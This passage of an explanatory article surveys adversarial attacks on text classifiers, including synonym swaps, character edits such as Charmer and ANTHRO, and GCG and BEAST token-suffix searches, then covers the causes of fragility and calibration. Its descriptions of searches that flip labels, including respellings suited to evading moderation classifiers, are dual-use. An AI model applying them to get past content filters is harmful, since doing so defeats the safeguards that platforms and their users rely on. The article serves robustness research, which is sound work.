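| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |

A more thorough search made little difference. With GeneticAttack's search method and the strict rules, the success rate on film-review sentences was 12.0%, and the search needed about 160 times as many classifier runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues also had little success with a word-level version of HotFlip. Under strict rules for synonyms, they found successful edits of one or two words for only 41 sentences, 2% of those that a sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), another evaluation of such methods, found that most of them fool the classifier but often produce unnatural language and fail to preserve the label.

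The strict rules probably underestimate the problem, though, because they reject edits that shift a review's meaning without changing whether it is positive. Jin's judges suggest that such edits are common. If 8% of TextFooler's edits changed the correct label, removing them would lower its success rate on film-review sentences from 87% to about 80%, still far above 10.6%. That estimate is rough because the 100 sentences came from an attack on an older network, and the edits that fooled BERT changed slightly more words.

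Automatic rules also reject some harmless synonyms. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on how far a replacement word could differ from the original, the attack's success rate on film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which words count as synonyms. Neither team had people check every successful edit, so the share of reviews with a valid one is uncertain.

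Some edits that pass the strict rules are clearly valid. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

### Misspellings and spellings found online

Character edits avoid much of this dispute, because a reader who recognises the intended word still understands the sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to label 600 news items, half of them edited by HotFlip. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the edited items, a far smaller drop than the classifier's.

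Abad Rocamora and colleagues built Charmer, a search that uses single-character edits. It puts a space at each position in turn to find where the classifier is most sensitive, then tries every character at the most sensitive positions. It keeps the edit that does the most harm and repeats the process until the label changes. Charmer changed BERT's label on 98.5% of AG News items, with an average of 3.7 character edits. TextFooler changed the same classifier's label on 79% of items and altered 53 characters on average. Charmer also succeeded more than 95% of the time against classifiers built on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two larger language models.

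Even a few edits can look odd. A space in the middle of a word or a capital at the end of one is easy to read, but people rarely type either by accident. Le, Lee and colleagues addressed this problem in *Perturbations in the Wild* by collecting spellings that people had already used. Their program, ANTHRO, drew over 600,000 variants from 18 million texts, including social media posts, news comments and search queries. It groups words using an extended form of Soundex, an old method that gives similar-sounding names the same code. For each word in a message, it looks up the spellings that share the word's code and differ from it by at most one character. It then searches through them much as TextFooler searches through synonyms.

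The team tested ANTHRO on three public datasets of abusive comments. On average, it changed the label of 75% of the comments that BERT had labelled correctly and 85% of those that RoBERTa had. The abstract's higher figures, 83% and 91%, are for ANTHRO combined with TextBugger, an older program that generates its own misspellings. For those tests, the team corrected the texts' spelling and cleaned them in other ways before classifying them.

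Professional annotators compared ANTHRO's and TextBugger's edits of the same comments. They preferred ANTHRO's 75% of the time for preserving meaning and 70% of the time for looking human-written. Crowd workers gave similar answers, and each figure is based on about 50 observations. Because the annotators were choosing between two edited texts, their preference does not show that ANTHRO's edits would meet Morris and colleagues' standard for preserving meaning.

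These results answer the complaint that searches use spellings nobody would write, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary typing errors. Many of the source texts were abusive, and people who write abuse online often respell words on purpose, to add emphasis or avoid moderation. ANTHRO also picks the available spelling that most harms the classifier, while a person who mistypes a word does not. Its success rates are therefore much more relevant to a forum whose users try to evade its classifier than to the shop in the earlier example, whose customers want their messages to reach the right department.

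### Do larger models resist a search better?

Zhao and colleagues found that larger models usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy to random typos. For worst-case edits, the results are less consistent in the largest study across model sizes, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The six tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations and deciding which of two words is longer.

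Each search in this study adds a string of tokens, usually nonsense, to the end of the text rather than introducing typos. A reader would notice the string immediately but could normally still tell whether the email was spam. The team checked a sample by hand to confirm that the correct labels had not changed. The three search methods had different budgets.

| Method | Tokens added | How it chooses them | Budget per text |
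|---|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | 10 | at random | 1,280 tries |
| GCG | 10 | improves them one at a time, using the network's gradients | 10 rounds on three tasks, 2 on the others |
| BEAST | 25 | extends the seven best strings by one token per round | 25 rounds |

Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on choosing the less harmful conversation, but not on spam. Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed these patterns. On spam, for example, the smallest Pythia model scored at least 98%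 and the largest at least 99%.

More computing power helped the attacker much more predictably, and success rates rose smoothly as the search ran longer. Larger Pythia models took more rounds to fool, while Qwen models of different sizes took about the same number. Each round uses more computing power on a larger model, so attacking one always uses more in total, even when the number of rounds is the same.

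More recent work on scale has mostly not measured the effect of a deliberate search. *FLUKE* (2025), for example, compared three Llama 3.1 models on school mathematics without searching for the worst edit. Its score for the harm done by spelling changes fell from 10% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 2% for those with 70 billion and 405 billion. For edits involving negation, the scores were 22%, 17% and 18%, in order of model size. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per test, so chance could explain differences of a few points.

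*FLUKE*'s finding that larger models are more robust to spelling changes is compatible with Howe's mixed results. If a larger model reduces the number of harmful edits from 50 per message to five, random noise will do a tenth of the damage, but a thorough search will still find one of the five.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) makes a stronger claim for size. Its theory predicts that, for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, the largest disturbance a model can safely tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. In the main experiments, the tolerated disturbance grew with capacity to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Those experiments used synthetic linear regression, in which a model predicts numbers from artificial data, so they are weak evidence about text classifiers.

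Howe and colleagues found a much more consistent gain from adversarial training, which teaches the model to label edited texts correctly. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the edited texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts from the pool and the original training data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computing power in total.

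The attacker still had the advantage at every model size tested. When the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate with less than twice as much computing power as before. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and the team suggests that it could eventually reverse if the trend continues. The protection also depended on where the nonsense tokens were added. After training on nonsense at the end of a text, larger models kept most of their robustness when it came nine-tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning.

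## Why can a few characters change the prediction?

Random typos change some predictions, and edits found by deliberate search change many more. Researchers have proposed four causes: the way text is split into tokens, shortcuts in the training data, small changes that add up to a large one, and behaviour that the training data do not determine. These causes overlap, and all four may contribute to a single changed prediction.

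### A typo replaces familiar tokens with unfamiliar ones

BERT's vocabulary has an entry for most common words. When a word is missing, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. In an example from *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), "trust" is a single token, but swapping two letters gives "trsut", which splits into "t" and "rsut". The two results come from two tokenizers that Sperduti and Moreo built, one from ordinary Wikipedia text and one from Wikipedia text with each word's inner letters rearranged. Google's original tokenizer follows the same procedure but may split "trsut" in a different place.

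The network then looks up a vector for each token number. This step doesn't compare spellings, so the vectors for "t" and "rsut" need not resemble the one for "trust". The extra token also shifts every later token by one position, and BERT adds a different vector for each position. The layers mix these changes into the other vectors, including the one for the marker in front of the text. The classification head multiplies the marker's changed vector by the same weights, so it gets different logits. In the shop example, "paymnets" cut the logit margin from 1.5 to 0.5.

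Splitting a word causes trouble when the network has rarely seen the pieces together in training, as with "t" followed by "rsut". Sperduti and Moreo's ordinary tokenizer also splits the correctly spelt "complain" into "compl" and "ain", but that pair appears often in training, so the network can learn what it means.

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, measured how many tokens typos add to the input. They fine-tuned BERT on correctly spelt text and tested it on text with typos from MulTypo, the program that imitates keyboard errors. At four typos per ten words, far more than most people make, the token count grew by about 30%. BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on film reviews and 23.7% on sentence pairs. A model that reads text as an image lost only 3.5% and 7.2%, but it was less accurate on clean text and its training differed in other ways, so the comparison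 does not isolate the effect of tokenization.

A typo can have an effect even if it doesn't add tokens. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that typos that left the token count unchanged turned the vector at the typo's position by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three recent language models. The disturbance shrank to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

### When context repairs the damage

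The rest of a sentence often reveals what a misspelt word should be. Sperduti and Moreo studied the extreme case of a model that ignores the order of the letters between the first and the last, and so represents "form" and "from" identically. Such collisions are rare in English. Only 1,372 of the 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, collide with another.

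Sperduti and Moreo then blanked these words out of 2.55 million sentences and had BERT choose between the words that fitted the scrambled letters. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time, but did much worse on some pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre" (39%), which can appear in similar sentences.

Classifying a misspelt message is harder than this test, because the other words in the test sentences were spelt correctly and BERT usually had only two candidates. Always choosing the more common word would have scored well on pairs such as "could" and "cloud". A classifier reading a typo gets misleading pieces instead of a blank, and a short message may have few other words to go on. "My card shows two paymnets for one order" still has "card" and "order" to suggest a billing problem, but "paymnet problem" has almost nothing to suggest one.

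Networks can also learn to read strange spellings. Sperduti and Moreo trained one small BERT on ordinary Wikipedia text and another on text in which the inner letters of every longer word were sorted alphabetically. After the same amount of training, the first model averaged 0.712 on eight language tasks and the second 0.675. With four times as much training, the second reached 0.709. This suggests that strange spellings cause errors largely because they are unfamiliar. It does not show that a network can learn every typo, because the training text always spelt a given word the same strange way, whereas typists misspell it in many ways.

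Tokenization doesn't explain every changed prediction. Replacing "film" with "films" changed BERT's label for a film review, even though both are common words. Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a classifier that read single characters and so had no word pieces to break, and the attack still succeeded almost every time.

### How training produces shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. Suppose 95% of the shop's training messages that contain "order" are about billing. A classifier can make fewer errors by giving "order" a high billing weight, although customers also write about orders when the website crashes. If a customer writes "purchase" instead of "order", the correct label stays the same, but the classifier loses some of its evidence for billing.

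The usual training method does not distinguish such a feature from a sound one. It minimises the loss −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the correct label. For each example, the push on the correct label's logit is 1 − p, which is 0.40 at p = 0.60 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a shortcut gives the right answer with high confidence on most examples, those examples hardly change the weights, even if the network has learned nothing else about them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) measured this effect on online comments. In a conventional classifier, the training signal from examples that fitted the shortcut quickly vanished. The few examples that contradicted it kept a strong signal for longer, but a large network can memorise those one by one.

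*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports shortcuts in SNLI, a widely used set of sentence pairs. Researchers built SNLI by showing paid workers photo captions and asking them to write three sentences for each: one that must be true given the caption, one that might be true and one that must be false. A classifier then has to identify which kind of sentence it has been given, which should be impossible without the caption.

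Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the new sentences alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the workers' word choices and sentence lengths were related to the labels. To write a false sentence, they often added "no" or "nobody", or described people as sleeping. To write a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal", perhaps because an example in the instructions did so. Sentences that might be true tended to be longer.

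The team then tested three stronger models that were given the captions. The best of them scored 93.4% on the items that the word counter had got right and 72.7% on the others. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstated how well it compared the two sentences, although some of the gap may arise because the second group is harder for reasons unrelated to the clues. The model must still have used the captions to some extent, because 72.7% is far above chance.

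Text written by a language model can contain the same clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on sentences written by GPT-4. A BERT classifier trained on the SNLI sentences without their captions scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Developers who generate training data this way may therefore reproduce the same shortcuts in a stronger form.

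Finding shortcuts by hand is slow, because a dataset can contain many weak ones. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to automate part of the work. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. Edited texts then help determine whether the classifier relies on the pattern.

Shortcuts explain flips caused by adding or removing a particular word better than they explain flips caused by an arbitrary typo. A typo can destroy a shortcut word, but it can just as easily destroy a word the classifier was right to use.

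### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A generative classifier scores how likely the text is under each label, so it has to model every word. Li and colleagues argue that this keeps it from relying on a shortcut alone. They tested this on CivilComments, a public set of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Many comments mention a religion, race, gender or sexual orientation, and a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as evidence of toxicity. Researchers usually measure reliance on this shortcut by worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and identity.

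Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, used the same dataset and came to the opposite conclusion.

| Team and model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li, conventional classifier | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Li, generative classifier of the same size | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa, BERT | 93.0% | 44.8% |
| Kasa, generative GPT-2 | 88.3% | 32.8% |

The overall scores offer a possible explanation. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model scored 88.6% overall. Its score of 0% on its worst group and its other reported score both match what a program would get by calling every comment non-toxic, so about 88.6% of the comments must be non-toxic. Li's generative classifier scored well below that overall, so it must have called many harmless comments toxic. A classifier that labels more comments toxic also catches more of the toxic comments in each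 identity group, whether or not it relies on the shortcut.

In reply, Li and colleagues report that, across many training runs, generative models did better on the worst group than conventional models would at the same overall accuracy. A more direct test would be to adjust both classifiers so that they label the same share of comments as toxic, then compare their results for each group.

The two teams also disagree about artificial data. Li and colleagues compared two classic statistical methods on data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many irrelevant features. The generative method barely used the shortcut, but it did worse than the other method when the reliable feature became noisier. Kasa and colleagues object that this generative method assumes data that follows a bell curve, as most of the features Li's team generated did. They instead trained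 two small neural networks of nearly equal size, and the generative one relied more on the shortcut.

Their clearest example with real text used film reviews. They had a language model rewrite the reviews so that up to 90% of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and up to 90% of the negative ones in mock-Shakespearean English. For the test reviews, they assigned the styles at random. At the 90% setting, BERT labelled only about 27% of the reviews correctly in its worst combination of style and sentiment, and the generative GPT-2 labelled almost none correctly in its own. Neither type of classifier reliably avoids shortcuts, and current evidence gives developers no good reason to choose a generative one for that purpose.

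### Many small changes add up

A classification head computes each label's logit as a weighted sum, w·x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d, where x is the vector for the message and w holds the label's weights. The margin between two labels is also a weighted sum of the x_i, and its weights are the differences between the two labels' weights. If an edit shifts each x_i by a small amount, the margin changes by the sum of each shift times the corresponding difference in weights.

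Suppose the weights for the margin are all 0.1 or −0.1, and an edit shifts each of the d numbers in the vector up or down by 0.02. If every shift lowers the margin, the margin falls by d × 0.1 × 0.02. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical change is only √d × 0.1 × 0.02.

| Numbers in the vector (d) | Change if all shifts lower the margin | Typical change if directions are random |
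|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 768, as in BERT | 1.54 | 0.055 |

The customer's original message had a margin of 1.5, so the coordinated shift would be just large enough to change its label, while the random one would hardly affect the margin. With 768 numbers, the coordinated shift is about 28 times as large as the random one. This helps explain why a search does so much more damage than random typos, since a search looks for edits whose effects add up against the correct label.

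The argument is incomplete for text because a word cannot be changed by 2%. Replacing a token swaps its whole vector for another, and only a limited number of replacements are available. If the small coordinated shifts occur, they occur in the vector that the network's layers produce. The calculation explains how a modest change in that vector could be enough to alter the prediction, but not which edits cause such a change or why an ordinary typo would.

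Small changes can also add up in generative classifiers, which score a label by summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens. A shift of 0.01 per token would come to 0.1 over 10 tokens and 2.0 over 200. Kasa and colleagues prove in *Same Text, Different Prediction* that the largest possible change in such a score grows with the length of the text. Their proof concerns small numerical differences between machines, but a typo near the start of a message could have a similar effect, because it changes the context for every token after it. The proof gives only an upper limit, and in practice many of the shifts may cancel or affect all labels equally.

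### Training leaves some behaviour open

Suppose every billing message in the shop's training data contains both "card" and "payments", and no other message contains either word. A simple classifier adds a weight for each word it finds and answers "billing" if the total is above 0.5. The three classifiers below fit the training data equally well.

| Weight for "card" | Weight for "payments" | Total, both words correct | Total, "payments" misspelt | Total, "card" misspelt |
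|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three also get the same score on any test set in which the two words always appear together. Only the classifier with equal weights handles both misspellings correctly, but training can fit the examples without finding it. Which classifier training finds can depend on the starting weights, the order of the examples or the design of the network. This is usually called underspecification, the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022) by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues.

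Real classifiers show the same pattern. Kasa and colleagues trained two further models on CivilComments, one that predicts the label as the next word after the comment and one that fills it in as a missing word. The pretrained versions both scored 92.5% overall, but worst-group accuracy was 40.6% for the next-word model and 50.0% for the missing-word model. When trained from scratch, both scored 92.1% overall, but the next-word model now had the higher worst-group accuracy, 54.0% against 44.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be due to chance, but underspecification predicts chance differences that don't show up in the overall score.

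These differences are between groups of comments, not between original and edited texts. The spam classifiers of Howe and colleagues are more relevant because their nearly equal test scores did not indicate how well each resisted a search.

Training the same design repeatedly can also give different results. Tang and colleagues trained their image-reading model ten times on the same 24,000 film-review examples, changing only the random seed. Every run labelled more than 99.8% of the training examples correctly. On new reviews, eight runs scored between 85.7% and 88.0%, and the other two scored about 68%. An ordinary test would catch those two runs but would miss a difference that appears only on misspelt messages.

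Underspecification explains why equally accurate classifiers can differ on altered text, but not why nearly all of them get worse. That shared decline must come from one of the other causes, such as a tokenizer that breaks up every misspelt word.

### When the classifier ignores an edit that matters

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when an edit changes the correct label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested this with sentence pairs. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge". BERT, trained on a large public set of sentence pairs called MNLI, predicted that the first sentence implied the second for every pair of this kind, so its accuracy on them was 0%, where guessing would give 50%.

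The cause was probably a shortcut based on shared words. McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MNLI's training data whose second sentence used only words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them had a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label those 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut, "a negation in one sentence means a contradiction", and still keep the first.

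BERT could use word order in some cases. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and other researchers had found that it could tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added examples of the missing kind to the training data, the failures became less severe, which also suggests that the data was a main cause. The test used a 2019 model and sentences built from templates, so the 0% is weak evidence of how often current classifiers make this mistake on real messages. Researchers have since looked for similar failures with negation in deployed services, including Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity.

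### Why reducing one failure can increase the other

If a developer trains the shop's classifier to label every one-letter variant of "I can not log in" as "technical", the classifier handles typos better but also gives that label to "I can now log in", which means the opposite.

Training a classifier to ignore typos can also make it ignore negations. Suppose a classifier uses two features, with weights 2 and 1, and a message has a margin of 1.5. A harmless typo shifts the features by 1 and 0, and a negation shifts them by 1 and 0.5. The typo lowers the margin by 2 × 1 = 2 and the negation lowers it by 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so both change the label. Training on typos alone can reduce the first weight to 0, so that the typo has no effect. But the negation then lowers the margin by only 0.5, which is too little to change the label. If the second weight rose to 4, the negation would lower the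 margin by 2 and change the label again, and the typo would still have no effect. Adding examples in which a negation changes the label would push training to raise the second weight, which examples with typos don't do.

The scrambled-word experiments provide some evidence of this trade-off. Sperduti and Moreo trained another small BERT on text with all the letters of each longer word sorted alphabetically, which makes it immune to any rearrangement within those words. It scored 0.858 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, about the same as the 0.847 of the model trained on ordinary text. It scored 0.072 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, compared with 0.195 for the ordinary model. Both grammar scores are poor, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that ignoring letter order hurts performance more on tasks that need it.

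Removing a shortcut from the data can backfire in a similar way. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every contradictory sentence with the word "no" from the training set. The remaining sentences with "no" would then mostly have the other two labels, and a classifier could learn that "no" is evidence against a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead, so that the classifier can't predict the label from the word alone and has to use the rest of the sentence.

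## Why is the classifier often certain when it is wrong?

A typo can move a message across the boundary between two labels, and the classifier may then report a confidence of 0.9 or more in the wrong one. The loss that training minimises and the softmax formula explain much of this high confidence, which crossing the boundary does not explain on its own.

### Training rewards larger margins without limit

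With two labels, the loss on a training example depends only on m, the correct label's logit minus the other label's:

loss = −log p = log(1 + e^−m)

The classifier is right as soon as the margin m is above zero. The loss is still close to 0.69 at that point, and it keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. The table shows three margins.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss if the answer is right | Error rate that the confidence implies |
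|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 1 in 149 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 0.00012 | 1 in 8,100 |

Softmax uses exponentials, so a modest increase in the gap between the two leading logits turns a fairly confident answer into a near-certain one. If the gap is nine, the confidence is 0.9999. The formula has no term for how familiar the text is, so the same gap gives the same confidence even when a word is misspelt.

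Suppose a classifier labels every training message correctly with a margin of 2. Doubling all its logits changes no label, but it cuts the training loss from 0.127 to 0.018. On new messages, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and its margin before the doubling is 2 whether it is right or wrong. The doubling raises its confidence on these messages from 0.88, which is close to its accuracy, to 0.98, while its accuracy stays at 90%. The average loss on the new messages rises from 0.33 to 0.42, but this doesn't affect training because training uses only the old ones.

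*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a preprint by Pedro Brom, proves the general case. If a classifier gets every example right, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss. If it gets even one example wrong, scaling them up eventually raises the loss, but large networks can often fit all their training examples.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this process in an image classifier in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images rose. The network chose the correct label more often, but its probabilities became less accurate. Deeper and wider versions of the network were more overconfident.

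### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.80 are correct, 95% of those with confidence 0.95, and so on. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

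ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number across all bins. The next table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented messages to the shop.

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Share correct | Difference | Difference × share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
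| 0.70 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| Above 0.90 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.049, or about five percentage points.

Fine-tuned encoders are better calibrated than this on familiar text. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and found an ECE of 2.5 to 2.7 points on new examples from the same sources as the training data, and 7.0 to 12.6 points on examples from other sources. The pull towards larger margins therefore doesn't make every classifier badly overconfident, possibly because developers fine-tune encoders for only a few passes over the data.

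A low ECE can also hide overconfidence on some questions that is offset by underconfidence on others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, examined Laya, an open model that scores whatever list of labels its user supplies. Its ECE over 1,065 questions was 0.073, which looks tolerable. But on questions with twelve possible labels, its average confidence was 0.95 and its accuracy was 72%, while on multiple-choice questions with three to five labels, its confidence was slightly too low. Of the 184 twelve-label answers with a confidence of 0.99 or more, only 82% were correct. A language model wrote and labelled the questions, so "correct" means agreement with that model.

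Splitting the data into groups leaves fewer examples in each bin, so the accuracy within a bin varies more by chance. This variation gives even a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE above zero. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, which had 25 questions, chance alone could produce an ECE of 0.20.

### Why calibration cannot certify one answer

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If 1,000 messages each receive a confidence of 0.97 and 970 of the labels are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at that level, but 30 customers' messages still go to the wrong department. All 1,000 messages have the same score, so it can't be used to tell which 30 are wrong.

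The errors may also fall mostly on one kind of customer. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages contain typos, and the classifier gets 40 of those right, along with 930 of the other 950. It still gets 970 right in total, but for customers who make typos, it is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.97.

A classifier can be wrong even when it reports a probability of 1.00. Brom tested Jev, a commercial model that is available only through its vendor's interface and rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Jev returned 1.00 for 728 of 1,000 Portuguese requests, and four of those 728 answers were wrong. This 99.5% accuracy is compatible with good calibration, given the rounding, but software that treated 1.00 as a guarantee would have acted on all four errors.

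### Temperature scaling and its limits

Developers often correct overconfidence after training with temperature scaling. They divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

They choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept out of training. A value above 1 lowers the confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. For the customer's message about two payments, with logits of 3.0, 1.5 and −0.5, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.61. The order of the logits stays the same, so the label is still "billing" and the classifier makes the same errors. But 0.61 is below the shop's threshold of 0.70, so an employee would now read the message.

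Guo and colleagues found that this one number cut ECE by roughly half to three quarters on three of four text datasets. On the fourth, ECE was already below one percentage point.

A single temperature fails if different groups of messages need opposite corrections. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature for all of Laya's questions, the overall ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173, because the twelve-label questions needed much lower confidence and the larger group with three to five labels needed higher. Fitting a separate temperature for each group lowered the ECE to 0.039. Laya's settings caused part of the problem. They set the temperature to 0.1 for long lists of labels, and although the software raised this to 0.5, dividing by 0.5 still doubled every logit in the group that was already overconfident.

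The other weakness is that developers fit the temperature on one kind of text and then use it on another. Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same source. Desai and Durrett tested what happens when the sources differ, and the table shows their results for BERT. The third and fourth columns give the temperature that suited each kind of data, and the last two give the ECE on the new data before and after scaling with the temperature fitted on the old data.

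| Training data | New data | Best T, old data | Best T, new data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sentence pairs | MNLI sentence pairs | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Pairs of Quora questions | Pairs of tweets | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Choosing how a scene continues | A harder version of the task | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

The old temperature halved the error on the new sentence pairs, which needed a similar temperature. It helped only a little on the tweets and not at all on the harder scene task, both of which needed a much higher temperature. A developer can't tell which case applies without labelled examples of the new text.

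These shifts are much larger than a typo. In the last row, BERT's accuracy fell from 79% to 34%. Khan and Misri report that, on altered versions of their own questions, a correction fitted on clean text recovered 63% of the benefit under the worst alteration they tried. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, however, found that a temperature fitted on clean images left calibration error on degraded ones essentially unchanged. For typos in text, a correction fitted on clean messages is probably better than none, but the evidence comes from one model and artificial data.

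Developers can instead change the training target through label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct label to 0.9, for example, rather than 1. With two labels, the loss is then lowest at a margin of about 2.2 and rises if the margin grows larger. When Desai and Durrett trained RoBERTa this way, its ECE on the harder scene task fell from 11.9 to 2.1 points, but on the original task it rose from 1.8 to 8.8. Smoothing made the model too cautious on familiar text, but its lower confidence was closer to its accuracy on unfamiliar text.

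### Typos and near-certain answers

Brom's preprint, dated October 2026, contains the most direct test of how typing errors affect confident answers. He took voice-assistant requests in Portuguese and English from the MASSIVE collection and had the models choose among five intents for each request, one of them correct. He tested Jev and the 322-million-parameter multilingual version of Laya. He used Laya both as released and after fine-tuning, which for Portuguese used 11,274 clean requests.

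A program altered 1,000 test requests per language in five ways:

- keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, each a neighbouring key or a missing, doubled or transposed letter
- swapped neighbouring words
- lower case without punctuation
- missing accents
- a mixture of all of these.

The table gives the accuracy on the Portuguese requests.

| Model | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Mixture, 10% | Mixture, 20% |
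|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| Laya, as released | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.0% |

Fine-tuning put Laya ahead of Jev on clean text, but Laya lost that lead on noisy text. In English, typos in 10% of the words lowered Jev's score by 1.4 points and the fine-tuned Laya's by 2.4. Swapping words or removing punctuation made almost no difference to any of the models.

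Brom then ran the typo search mentioned earlier on 200 requests per language. At each step, the program tried single typos and kept the one that most lowered the probability of the original answer. In Portuguese, one typo changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers, and three typos changed 77.5%. For Laya as released, the figures were 69% and 96%.

On the clean text, the fine-tuned model's median confidence in the answers that the search later changed was 0.9999, and in Portuguese 88% of these answers had a confidence of at least 0.99. A confidence of 0.9999 means a logit gap of at least nine, and a few wrong letters were enough to reverse gaps of that size.

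The median confidence is not very surprising, because the search eventually changed most of the answers and the median therefore largely reflects how confident this model is in general. The overlap between groups is more informative. Answers changed by one, two and three typos had confidences that overlapped across the whole range, so a higher score did not reliably identify the answers that would withstand typos.

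The 0.9999 is also the confidence in the original answer, not in the wrong one. Brom prints three examples, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. In one, replacing "existe" with "exiate" in a question about cat groomers changes the label from a category for odd questions (confidence 0.9993) to "play game" (0.92). In another, the label for "open temprature" changes from a weather request (0.9993) to "play music" (0.33). The third wrong answer had a confidence of 0.90. A system that sent answers with confidence below 0.95 to a person would have sent all three. Three examples can't show how often that would happen, and the preprint does not report the typical confidence of the wrong answers.

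Brom wrote down the plan for these tests before running them but calls them exploratory, and he did not correct for the number of comparisons. He did not run the search on Jev, so its smaller losses under random typos do not show that it would resist a search better than Laya did.

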